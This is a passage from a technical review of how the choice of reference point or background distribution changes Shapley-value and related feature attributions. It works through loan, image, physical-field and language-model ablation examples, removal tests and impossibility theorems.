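None of the eight versions reliably improved the accuracy of people's decisions, but explanations based on the mean, on similar rows and on counterfactual inputs made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead analysts to rely too much on a model.

They attribute the differences between versions to the definitions, on the grounds that their networks reproduced the Shapley values accurately, but the accuracy varied by version. The networks' top feature matched that of a careful KernelSHAP calculation in 90% of cases for the zero reference, 63% for similar rows and 53% for counterfactual inputs. Some of what people saw in the last two conditions was therefore approximation error.

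### Excluding impossible inputs

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) keeps the background data but excludes hybrid inputs that break a known rule. In its loan example, an applicant's age determines another feature, life stage (young, middle or older), but KernelSHAP can still combine an age of 35 with "older". RelShap finds such rules in the database's structure and in the data, then averages only over hybrid inputs that obey them.

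For a rejected applicant aged 35, KernelSHAP gave life stage an attribution of 0.23, the largest of any feature. RelShap gave life stage zero and ranked age first. Lee and colleagues used every background row and every set of features in both calculations, so the difference was not due to sampling error.

They also tested nine datasets with four kinds of model and three ways of estimating Shapley values. On datasets where most rules were of the "age determines life stage" kind, on average 64% to 74% of the sets of known features led to impossible inputs that violated the rules. The range rose to 82% to 93% when they also traced each row back to the tables it came from, which yields more rules.

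Under the simpler rules, the top three features of the usual explanation and the RelShap explanation had an average Jaccard distance of 0.45. This distance is one minus the fraction of listed features that appear in both lists. Swapping one of three features gives 0.5, so the typical change was about one new feature in the top three. When the researchers also traced rows to their source tables, the effect varied widely. On TPC-H, a benchmark database of business orders, the average distance was between 0.91 and 0.96 for two of the estimators, so nearly the whole top three changed. With the strictest way of tracing rows, the average over all datasets was only 0.38, slightly below the researchers' baseline for random reshuffling.

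To test whether these changes are improvements, Lee and colleagues built a model for which the correct explanation is known. It returns 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else. If age and life stage contradict each other, it adds a number that depends on life stage. No real applicant triggers this addition. KernelSHAP triggered it in 31.8% of its sets of features, and the larger the addition, the more often KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age. Two methods that estimate which inputs are realistic triggered it in about 5% of sets. RelShap never triggered it and always gave age the larger attribution.

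The model does use life stage, but only for impossible inputs. Under the test, this behaviour is irrelevant, which is one of the disputed positions on dependent features. RelShap's rule also resembles conditional averaging when the dependence is strict. If two thermometers always show the same reading, the only permitted hybrid inputs have equal readings, so the thermometer that the model ignores again receives half the credit.

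### Images

For images, the usual reference points are black (all zeros), a uniform average colour and a blurred copy of the image. Another option is to average over a sample of other images. If a model adds up the brightness of six pixels in a row, with values 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the attribution of each pixel is its brightness minus its reference value. A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours, counting an end pixel twice.

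| Reference | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixels 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8 each | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 each |
| Mean brightness, 0.5 | 0.3 each | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 each |
| Blurred copy | 0 each | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 each |

With the black reference, the bright half of the row gets the credit. With the mean reference, attributions are positive in one half and negative in the other, and with the blurred reference, only the edge is highlighted. Blurring barely changes smooth areas, so they receive little or no credit even if the model depends on them. This model is linear, so a sample of reference images gives the same attributions as their average image.

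The reference also matters for real networks, which are far from linear, as it did when Schut and colleagues explained a toucan photograph against five reference images. Variants of integrated gradients have used blurring since at least 2020, when BlurIG replaced the straight line between image and reference with a series of increasingly blurred copies.

### Physical fields

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) measures how much explanations of models of physical systems change between two references. The models are neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another, such as a map of the ground to the flow of water through it. A second network, also called OperatorSHAP, learns to produce Shapley values for regions of the input. The paper compares a reference of zero everywhere with one that sets every unknown cell to the average of the field being explained.

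The comparison covered two systems. In the Darcy system, fluid flows through porous ground, and the input is a map of permeability (how easily fluid passes through). The other system models diffusion and sorption (the binding of a substance to a solid). There were 30 inputs, with three output locations each. Each explanation consisted of Shapley values for 1,024 cells and took about 300,000 model evaluations.

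The explanation maps under the two reference points had a median correlation of −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for diffusion and sorption. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two maps have the same pattern, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. One map would therefore have been almost useless for predicting the other.

Estimation error cannot explain this. When both methods used the same reference point, integrated gradients and Shapley values gave maps that correlated at 0.96 for Darcy flow, whichever reference point was used, and at 0.97 or above for diffusion and sorption. Changing the method therefore altered the explanation far less than changing the reference point.

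In Darcy flow, a cell with zero permeability acts as a solid block. With zero as the reference, credit concentrates in the cells around the output location, because blocking them stops fluid from reaching it. With the mean as the reference, no cell is blocked and the whole field contributes. Stiller and colleagues note that the two references are almost the same for heat and other fields whose average is already close to zero.

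Changing the reference can reverse the pattern of attributions, as a linear example with four cells shows. Let the model be 4x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃ + x₄ and the field (1, 3, 1, 3), which has a mean of 2 and gives a response of 14. The attributions are 4, 3, 4 and 3 against zero, and −4, 1, −4 and 1 against the mean. The correlation between the two lists is −1. Cells 1 and 3 have large weights but below-average values, so they add the most relative to zero but reduce the response relative to the mean.

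Although the maps differ, Stiller and colleagues conclude that the reference point did not meaningfully affect faithfulness, their measure of how well an explanation describes the model. To measure it, they draw 10,000 random sets of cells, reveal each set while keeping the other cells at the reference point, and compare the change in the response with the sum of the revealed cells' attributions. The score is R², which is 1 when the sums predict the changes perfectly.

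| System and number of cells | OperatorSHAP, zero reference | OperatorSHAP, mean reference |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy, 64 | 0.904 | 0.963 |
| Darcy, 1,024 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Diffusion–sorption, 64 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion–sorption, 1,024 | 0.994 | 0.915 |

The scores are all high but not identical, and neither reference point consistently scores higher. For Darcy flow with 64 cells, the share of variation that the attributions miss falls from about 10% to 4%.

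### Scores that share a reference with the explanation

We should expect both maps to score highly, because Stiller and colleagues score each explanation on inputs masked with its own reference point. In the four-cell example, both explanations have an R² of 1 on their own masked inputs. But if we score the explanation that uses the mean as its reference on inputs masked with zeros, weighting all 16 sets of cells equally, R² falls to −9.7. Revealing cell 1 then raises the response by 4, but the explanation predicts a fall of 4.

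For Shapley values, this kind of faithfulness score mainly measures how close the model's response is to a sum of separate contributions. In a 64-cell reaction-diffusion model, OperatorSHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.98 with the high-budget Shapley values but a faithfulness score of only 0.25. The attributions were accurate, but one number per cell could not describe the interactions between cells. A higher score for one reference point may therefore mean only that interactions are weaker around it.

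Deletion tests have the same problem. They replace features in order of attribution, highest first, and record how quickly the response falls. The replacement values are also a reference, so an explanation that uses the same reference has an advantage in the test. For the four-cell model, the response changes as follows:

| Replacement value in the test | Order from the zero explanation | Order from the mean explanation |
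|---|---|---|
| Zero | 14, 10, 6, 3, 0 | 14, 11, 8, 4, 0 |
| Mean | 14, 18, 22, 21, 20 | 14, 13, 12, 16, 20 |

The zero explanation scores better when the test replaces cells with zeros, and the mean explanation does when the test replaces them with the mean. A researcher could therefore make either explanation look better by reporting only one of these tests.

This affects how to interpret published rankings. Schut and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with zeros, so their deletion test measures how well a method finds pixels that lower a class probability when set to zero. A method that compares the image with other photographs could do badly on this test and still be correct for that comparison. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the zero reference had the best deletion score, but the definition of the score doesn't specify what replaces a removed feature, and replacing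 it with zero would favour the zero reference.

Removal tests are more informative when the reference stays the same. They can then compare two ways of estimating the same Shapley values, or show how many background rows an estimate needs. To compare reference points, one could run the test with several replacement values and look for an explanation that does well on all of them, but the four-cell example has no such explanation. Retraining the model without the removed features would avoid the need for replacement values, but the test would then evaluate a different model.

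Tests on people do not assume a replacement value, and they produced a different ranking of the references. The zero reference had the best deletion score but the worst rating for clarity. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of the standard numerical scores was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. People reported lower confidence when explanations concentrated credit on a few features, although researchers often assume that such explanations are easier to understand. Ratings are also limited, because an explanation can be clear to an analyst and still describe the model badly.

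### Words and activations in language models

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. As it processes a text, its internal components pass further numbers, called activations, to one another. To find out what a word or a component contributes, researchers remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. They call this ablation, and it needs a replacement value just as a missing income does. There are four common choices:

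1. Set the activation to zero.
2. Set it to its mean over many texts.
3. Use the value it takes on another text.
4. Set it to the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance, a method that Li and Janson proposed in 2024 and called optimal ablation.

The first, second and fourth are Dirac measures at different points, and the third draws from a data distribution. The mean and the least harmful constant are also single points, but they are computed from data, so they change with the collection of texts.

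In an invented model with two components, A and B, the choice of reference affects how important each one appears. The model adds their activations, and the sum is the correct answer. A's activation is 2 on three texts out of four and 10 on the fourth, while B's is always 5. The table gives the average error after replacing one of the two activations.

| Replacement | Error without A | Error without B |
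|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 |
| Value from another text, drawn at random | 3 | 0 |
| Least harmful constant | 2 | 0 |

B looks more important than A when we replace their outputs with zeros. With any other replacement, B has no importance, because its output is always the same number. The model depends on that number, but the number carries no information about the text. The least harmful constant for A is 2, its usual value. If we squared the errors before averaging them, the least harmful constant would be the mean, 4, and the second and fourth methods would give the same result.

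The fourth method can never give a larger error than the first two, because zero and the mean are among its candidate constants. It also can't give a larger error than a random draw from another text. Each draw acts as one constant, so the error under random draws is an average of the errors for different constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value. This guarantee fails if the replacement depends on the text. Researchers often take the replacement from a matched text, such as the same sentence with one name changed, and the component may well have the same activation on both texts. The error is then small because the component carries no information about the name, even if it carries a lot about the rest of the sentence.

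When researchers remove several components together, they must also decide whether to take all the replacement values from one text or from a separate text for each component. This is the same choice as the one between whole rows and separate draws. Separate texts can produce combinations of activations that never occur when the model runs normally.

Removing a word from the input involves similar choices. One can set the word's embedding to zero or to the average over the vocabulary, but neither usually corresponds to a real word. A word taken from another sentence is real, but it may make the sentence ungrammatical. Deleting the word needs no replacement, but it moves every later word forward, so the change in the output may partly reflect the new positions. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good", a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing "not"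 with "very" also makes the sentence positive, while "never" keeps it negative. The same word can therefore look decisive or nearly irrelevant, depending on its replacement.

Removal tests are circular here too. Researchers often test a circuit, a proposed set of important components, by removing everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. If they found the circuit by replacing activations with zeros, it will include components like B. Testing with zeros again will confirm that the circuit needs B, but testing with mean activations will show that the circuit works equally well without it.

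## Which measure answers which question?

Take a second lender, whose model is linear:

score = 2 · income + savings

Income and savings are both measured in units of 10,000 dollars and range from 0 to 10, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 14. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 5 scores 11, so the lender declines the application. In a linear model with marginal averaging, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the applicant's value minus the feature's mean under the reference measure, with the subtraction done first.

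| Reference | Mean income and savings | Average score | Income | Savings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirac at zero | 0 and 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | What makes up the 11 points? |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 5 and 5 | 15 | −4 | 0 | Why is the score 4 points below the average over the permitted range? |
| All applicants | 4 and 3 | 11 | −2 | 2 | How does this applicant differ from the average applicant? |
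| Approved applicants | 5 and 6 | 16 | −4 | −1 | Why is the score 5 points below the average for approved applicants? |

The contribution of savings changes sign because the applicant has saved more than the average applicant (3) but less than the average approved applicant (6). Another 10,000 dollars would add 1 point whichever reference is used. The sign therefore shows whether the applicant's savings are above or below the reference, not whether they should save more or less.

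The choice of reference measure affects what the lender tells the applicant. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) notes that US credit regulations require lenders to explain automatic decisions by naming the key factors behind an adverse outcome. Compared with approved applicants, both income and savings count against this applicant. Compared with all applicants, savings count in the applicant's favour, and compared with zero, nothing counts against them. An applicant who asks why the lender declined them needs the comparison with approved applicants.

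### When the mean is enough

A Dirac measure at (4, 3) gives the same attributions as the full set of applicants, because only the mean of the reference matters in this model. This does not hold for a curved model, such as the first lender's.

Even with a linear score, the mean is not enough if the lender explains the decision instead of the score. The average applicant, at (4, 3), scores 11 and is declined (decision 0), but the average decision over all applicants is the approval rate, which might be 30%.

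Conditional averaging also needs more than the mean. If income and savings were normally distributed with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, conditional averaging would give −3.25 for income and 3.25 for savings, whereas marginal averaging gives −2 and 2.

### A separate background for each case

Albini and colleagues argue that approved applicants as a group can still be a poor comparison. A customer with a new account and no mortgage may learn little from a comparison that includes many home-owners with older accounts. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, builds a background for each case:

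1. Find inputs that resemble the case but get the other decision. These are known as counterfactuals.
2. Use them as the background sample and compute Shapley values with marginal averaging.
3. For each feature, report whether the case would have to move up or down to reach the average counterfactual.

The definition allows a program to generate the counterfactuals, but in their main tests Albini and colleagues used the 100 nearest training rows that received the other prediction. In the lending example, suppose the two nearest approved applicants are at (4, 6) and (5, 4). Their mean is (4.5, 5), so income gets an attribution of −3 and savings get 0. Savings no longer count against the applicant, because these neighbours have on average saved the same amount as the applicant.

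The direction in step 3 is necessary because a Shapley value does not indicate whether to raise or lower a feature. In a linear model, moving an unfavourable feature towards the average counterfactual always improves the score, but in a curved model the score may get worse before it improves.

Albini and colleagues tested the method on two loan datasets and one on wine quality, using up to 4,000 unfavourable decisions from each. They simulated a user who changes only the few features that count most against them, in the reported direction, until the decision flips. They measured the size of each change by how many percentiles the features moved. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to the smaller change more often than backgrounds of all training rows, or of all rows with the opposite label or prediction.

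However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background. Counterfactual SHAP used directions specific to each case, while the other methods used one fixed direction per feature, based on its correlation with the outcome. Better directions may account for part of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage. No real applicants took part, so the result also depends on whether people would act like the simulated user.

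### Rows with the right output

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the question should determine the background distribution. The paper's main question is why a model returns a particular output instead of its average output, f₀. The proposed background consists of real rows whose outputs are each close to f₀:

1. Compute the model's output for every training row, and find its distance from f₀.
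2. Take a fixed number of rows, say 100, with outputs nearest to f₀.
3. Slide this window up or down the ordered outputs until the average output of the rows in it is as close as possible to f₀.
4. Pass these rows to SHAP as an ordinary background sample.

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f₀, apart from any small gap left after step 3. As the dataset grows and the window narrows, the background approaches the data distribution restricted to inputs with f(X) = f₀. The appropriate output level depends on the question. To explain why the lender declined someone, one would use applicants with scores near 14. To explain why a model classified a handwritten digit as a 5 and not a 9, one would use images with about equal scores for the two digits.

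The first assumption to test is that the question determines the background. Hentschel's own example is the model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and standard normal. Its average output is 2, and its output at (0, 0) is 1. Hentschel's published averages imply these attributions at (0, 0):

| Reference | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | −1 | 0 |
| Rows with outputs near 2 | −0.44 | −0.56 |
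| One constructed input with an output of 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |

All three references have an average output of 2, so each explanation accounts for the same shortfall of 1. Hentschel rejects the constructed input because it lies where there are few data, and prefers the rows with outputs near 2. But feature 2 is exactly at its population average, so someone who asks why the output is below average might expect it to get zero. With those rows as the reference, it gets −0.56 because inputs with outputs near 2 tend to have high values of feature 2. The question "why 1 and not 2?" fixes only the total. The person asking must also choose whether to compare with everyone or with cases whose output is average, and Hentschel acknowledges that these are different questions.

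For the linear lending model, the choice would make no difference if the applicants were spread symmetrically around their mean. Those with average scores would then have the same mean income and savings as all applicants.

The method also assumes that enough rows have outputs near f₀. Hentschel recommends widening the window where such rows are scarce and reporting the gap between the background's average output and f₀. However, the gap can be small even when no row has an output near f₀. Suppose f₀ is 0.5 and a classifier returns probabilities close to 0 for half the rows and close to 1 for the other half. A window of 100 rows could contain 50 of each and average exactly 0.5. The spread of the background's outputs would reveal this problem.

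Another drawback, which Counterfactual SHAP shares, is that the background now depends on the model. If a lender adds two scoring models together, the applicants with average scores under the sum may not have average scores under either model, so the two models' attributions may not add up to those of the sum. Attributions are also harder to compare across models, because a difference may come from the models or from their backgrounds.

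Hentschel tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The distance from the neutral output was 0.16 for 100 images chosen by the new method, 0.27 for 100 random images and 2.13 for a black image. Repeated random samples agreed on about 92% of the ten most important pixels, while the new method gave identical results each time. Both advantages follow largely from the design, which selects rows for neutrality and draws nothing at random. The tests do not show that the explanations are more useful. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, people rated explanations among the least clear when the background rows were selected by their outputs, although that version was meant to contrast outcomes.

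### Reporting the choice

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Two of the items concern the reference directly:

- **Item 3** asks for the reference point, such as zero or the mean, or for the reference distribution and the number of samples drawn from it.
- **Item 4** asks how the method defines an unknown feature: with a single reference, marginal averaging, conditional averaging or another rule.

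Other items help readers interpret the reference. Item 1 covers which output the study explains. In the lending example, that output determines whether the mean applicant can stand in for all applicants. Item 7 covers random seeds and sampling uncertainty, and item 10 covers known failure modes.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a 14-feature credit risk model. In the sample report, they state that the study used marginal averaging over 1,000 reference rows from the training data, and warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71. They also claim that there is no sampling error because the algorithm is exact. But it is exact only for those 1,000 rows. If the training set is larger, another 1,000 rows would give somewhat different attributions.

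The checklist, which is a proposal and not an agreed standard, does not require a study to state its question. When a declined applicant asks why they were declined, the lender could complete every item and still send them the comparison with all applicants. Reporting the reference's average output would expose the mismatch, because the average output for all applicants is 11, the same as the declined applicant's output.

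### What no choice of reference can settle

Many people want an attribution to tell them what the model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot guarantee this under any fixed reference measure that meets a mild condition.

Two invented models with income as their only feature show the difficulty. Model A returns 2 · income. Model B's output rises by 4 per unit of income until income reaches 2, falls by 2 per unit until income reaches 4, and then rises linearly to 22.67 at an income of 10.

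| At an income of 3 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 6 | 6 |
| Attribution, Dirac at zero | 6 | 6 |
| Attribution, uniform from 0 to 10 | −4 | −4 |
| Effect of slightly more income, per unit | +2 | −2 |

An applicant who sees either attribution, or even both, cannot tell whether earning more would help.

The theorems cover methods that are complete and, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, explain each feature from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any case, feature and reference measure, some model combines any chosen behaviour near the case with any chosen attribution for the feature. With one feature, this is because completeness makes the attribution equal to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the reference measure, and altering the model far from the case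 changes this average without affecting the model's behaviour nearby.

No rule for reading the attribution can therefore reliably distinguish one local behaviour from another. For each of the two behaviours, Bilodeau and colleagues measure a rule's worst-case probability of being right about models with that behaviour. The two probabilities can never sum to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

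The proof requires that part of the reference measure lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models include simple functions with a bend. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second condition, but linear models do not. If we know that a model is linear, we can recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its reference mean. For income under the uniform measure, the coefficient is −4 / (3 − 5) = 2.

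The theorems fix the reference in advance, whereas Hentschel and Albini and colleagues use the model to choose it, but this does not remove the problem. With a single feature, their attributions depend only on the model's responses to the case and to the data rows. Two models can have the same responses, and therefore the same attributions, but slope in opposite directions at the case.

These are worst-case results, but failures are also common on average in a very simple class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered curves axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random. Under a condition on the reference, the attribution at x = 1 had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these curves. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. Predictions from SHAP and integrated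 gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorems, because the prediction rule treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help. This rule can fail even for a linear model. In the comparison with approved applicants, income gets an attribution of −4, although more income raises the score. The rule works in a linear model if every case lies above the reference, which may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean.

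Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For ten features, they calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features.

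Direct querying also uses a measure concentrated near the case. For models A and B, we can average the response over incomes from 3 to 4 and subtract the average over incomes from 2 to 3. The result is 2 for model A and −2 for model B, which correctly distinguishes them. These differences do not add up to the gap between the response and a reference average, so this approach gives up completeness, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau proposed doing for other reasons.

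Sarpong and Commey cite these results as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the theorems concern what an attribution reveals about a model, and two methods could agree while both are uninformative. The theorem by Bhattacharjee and colleagues about discarding features does allow a conclusion about the model, but only from attributions for every combination of feature values.

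*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes to a similarly pessimistic conclusion about sets of models that predict equally well. It claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The core proof takes four lines and was checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. With the two perfect thermometers, a faithful ranking puts one first for the model x₁ and the other first for x₂, and conditional averaging is stable only because it ranks the two thermometers equally.
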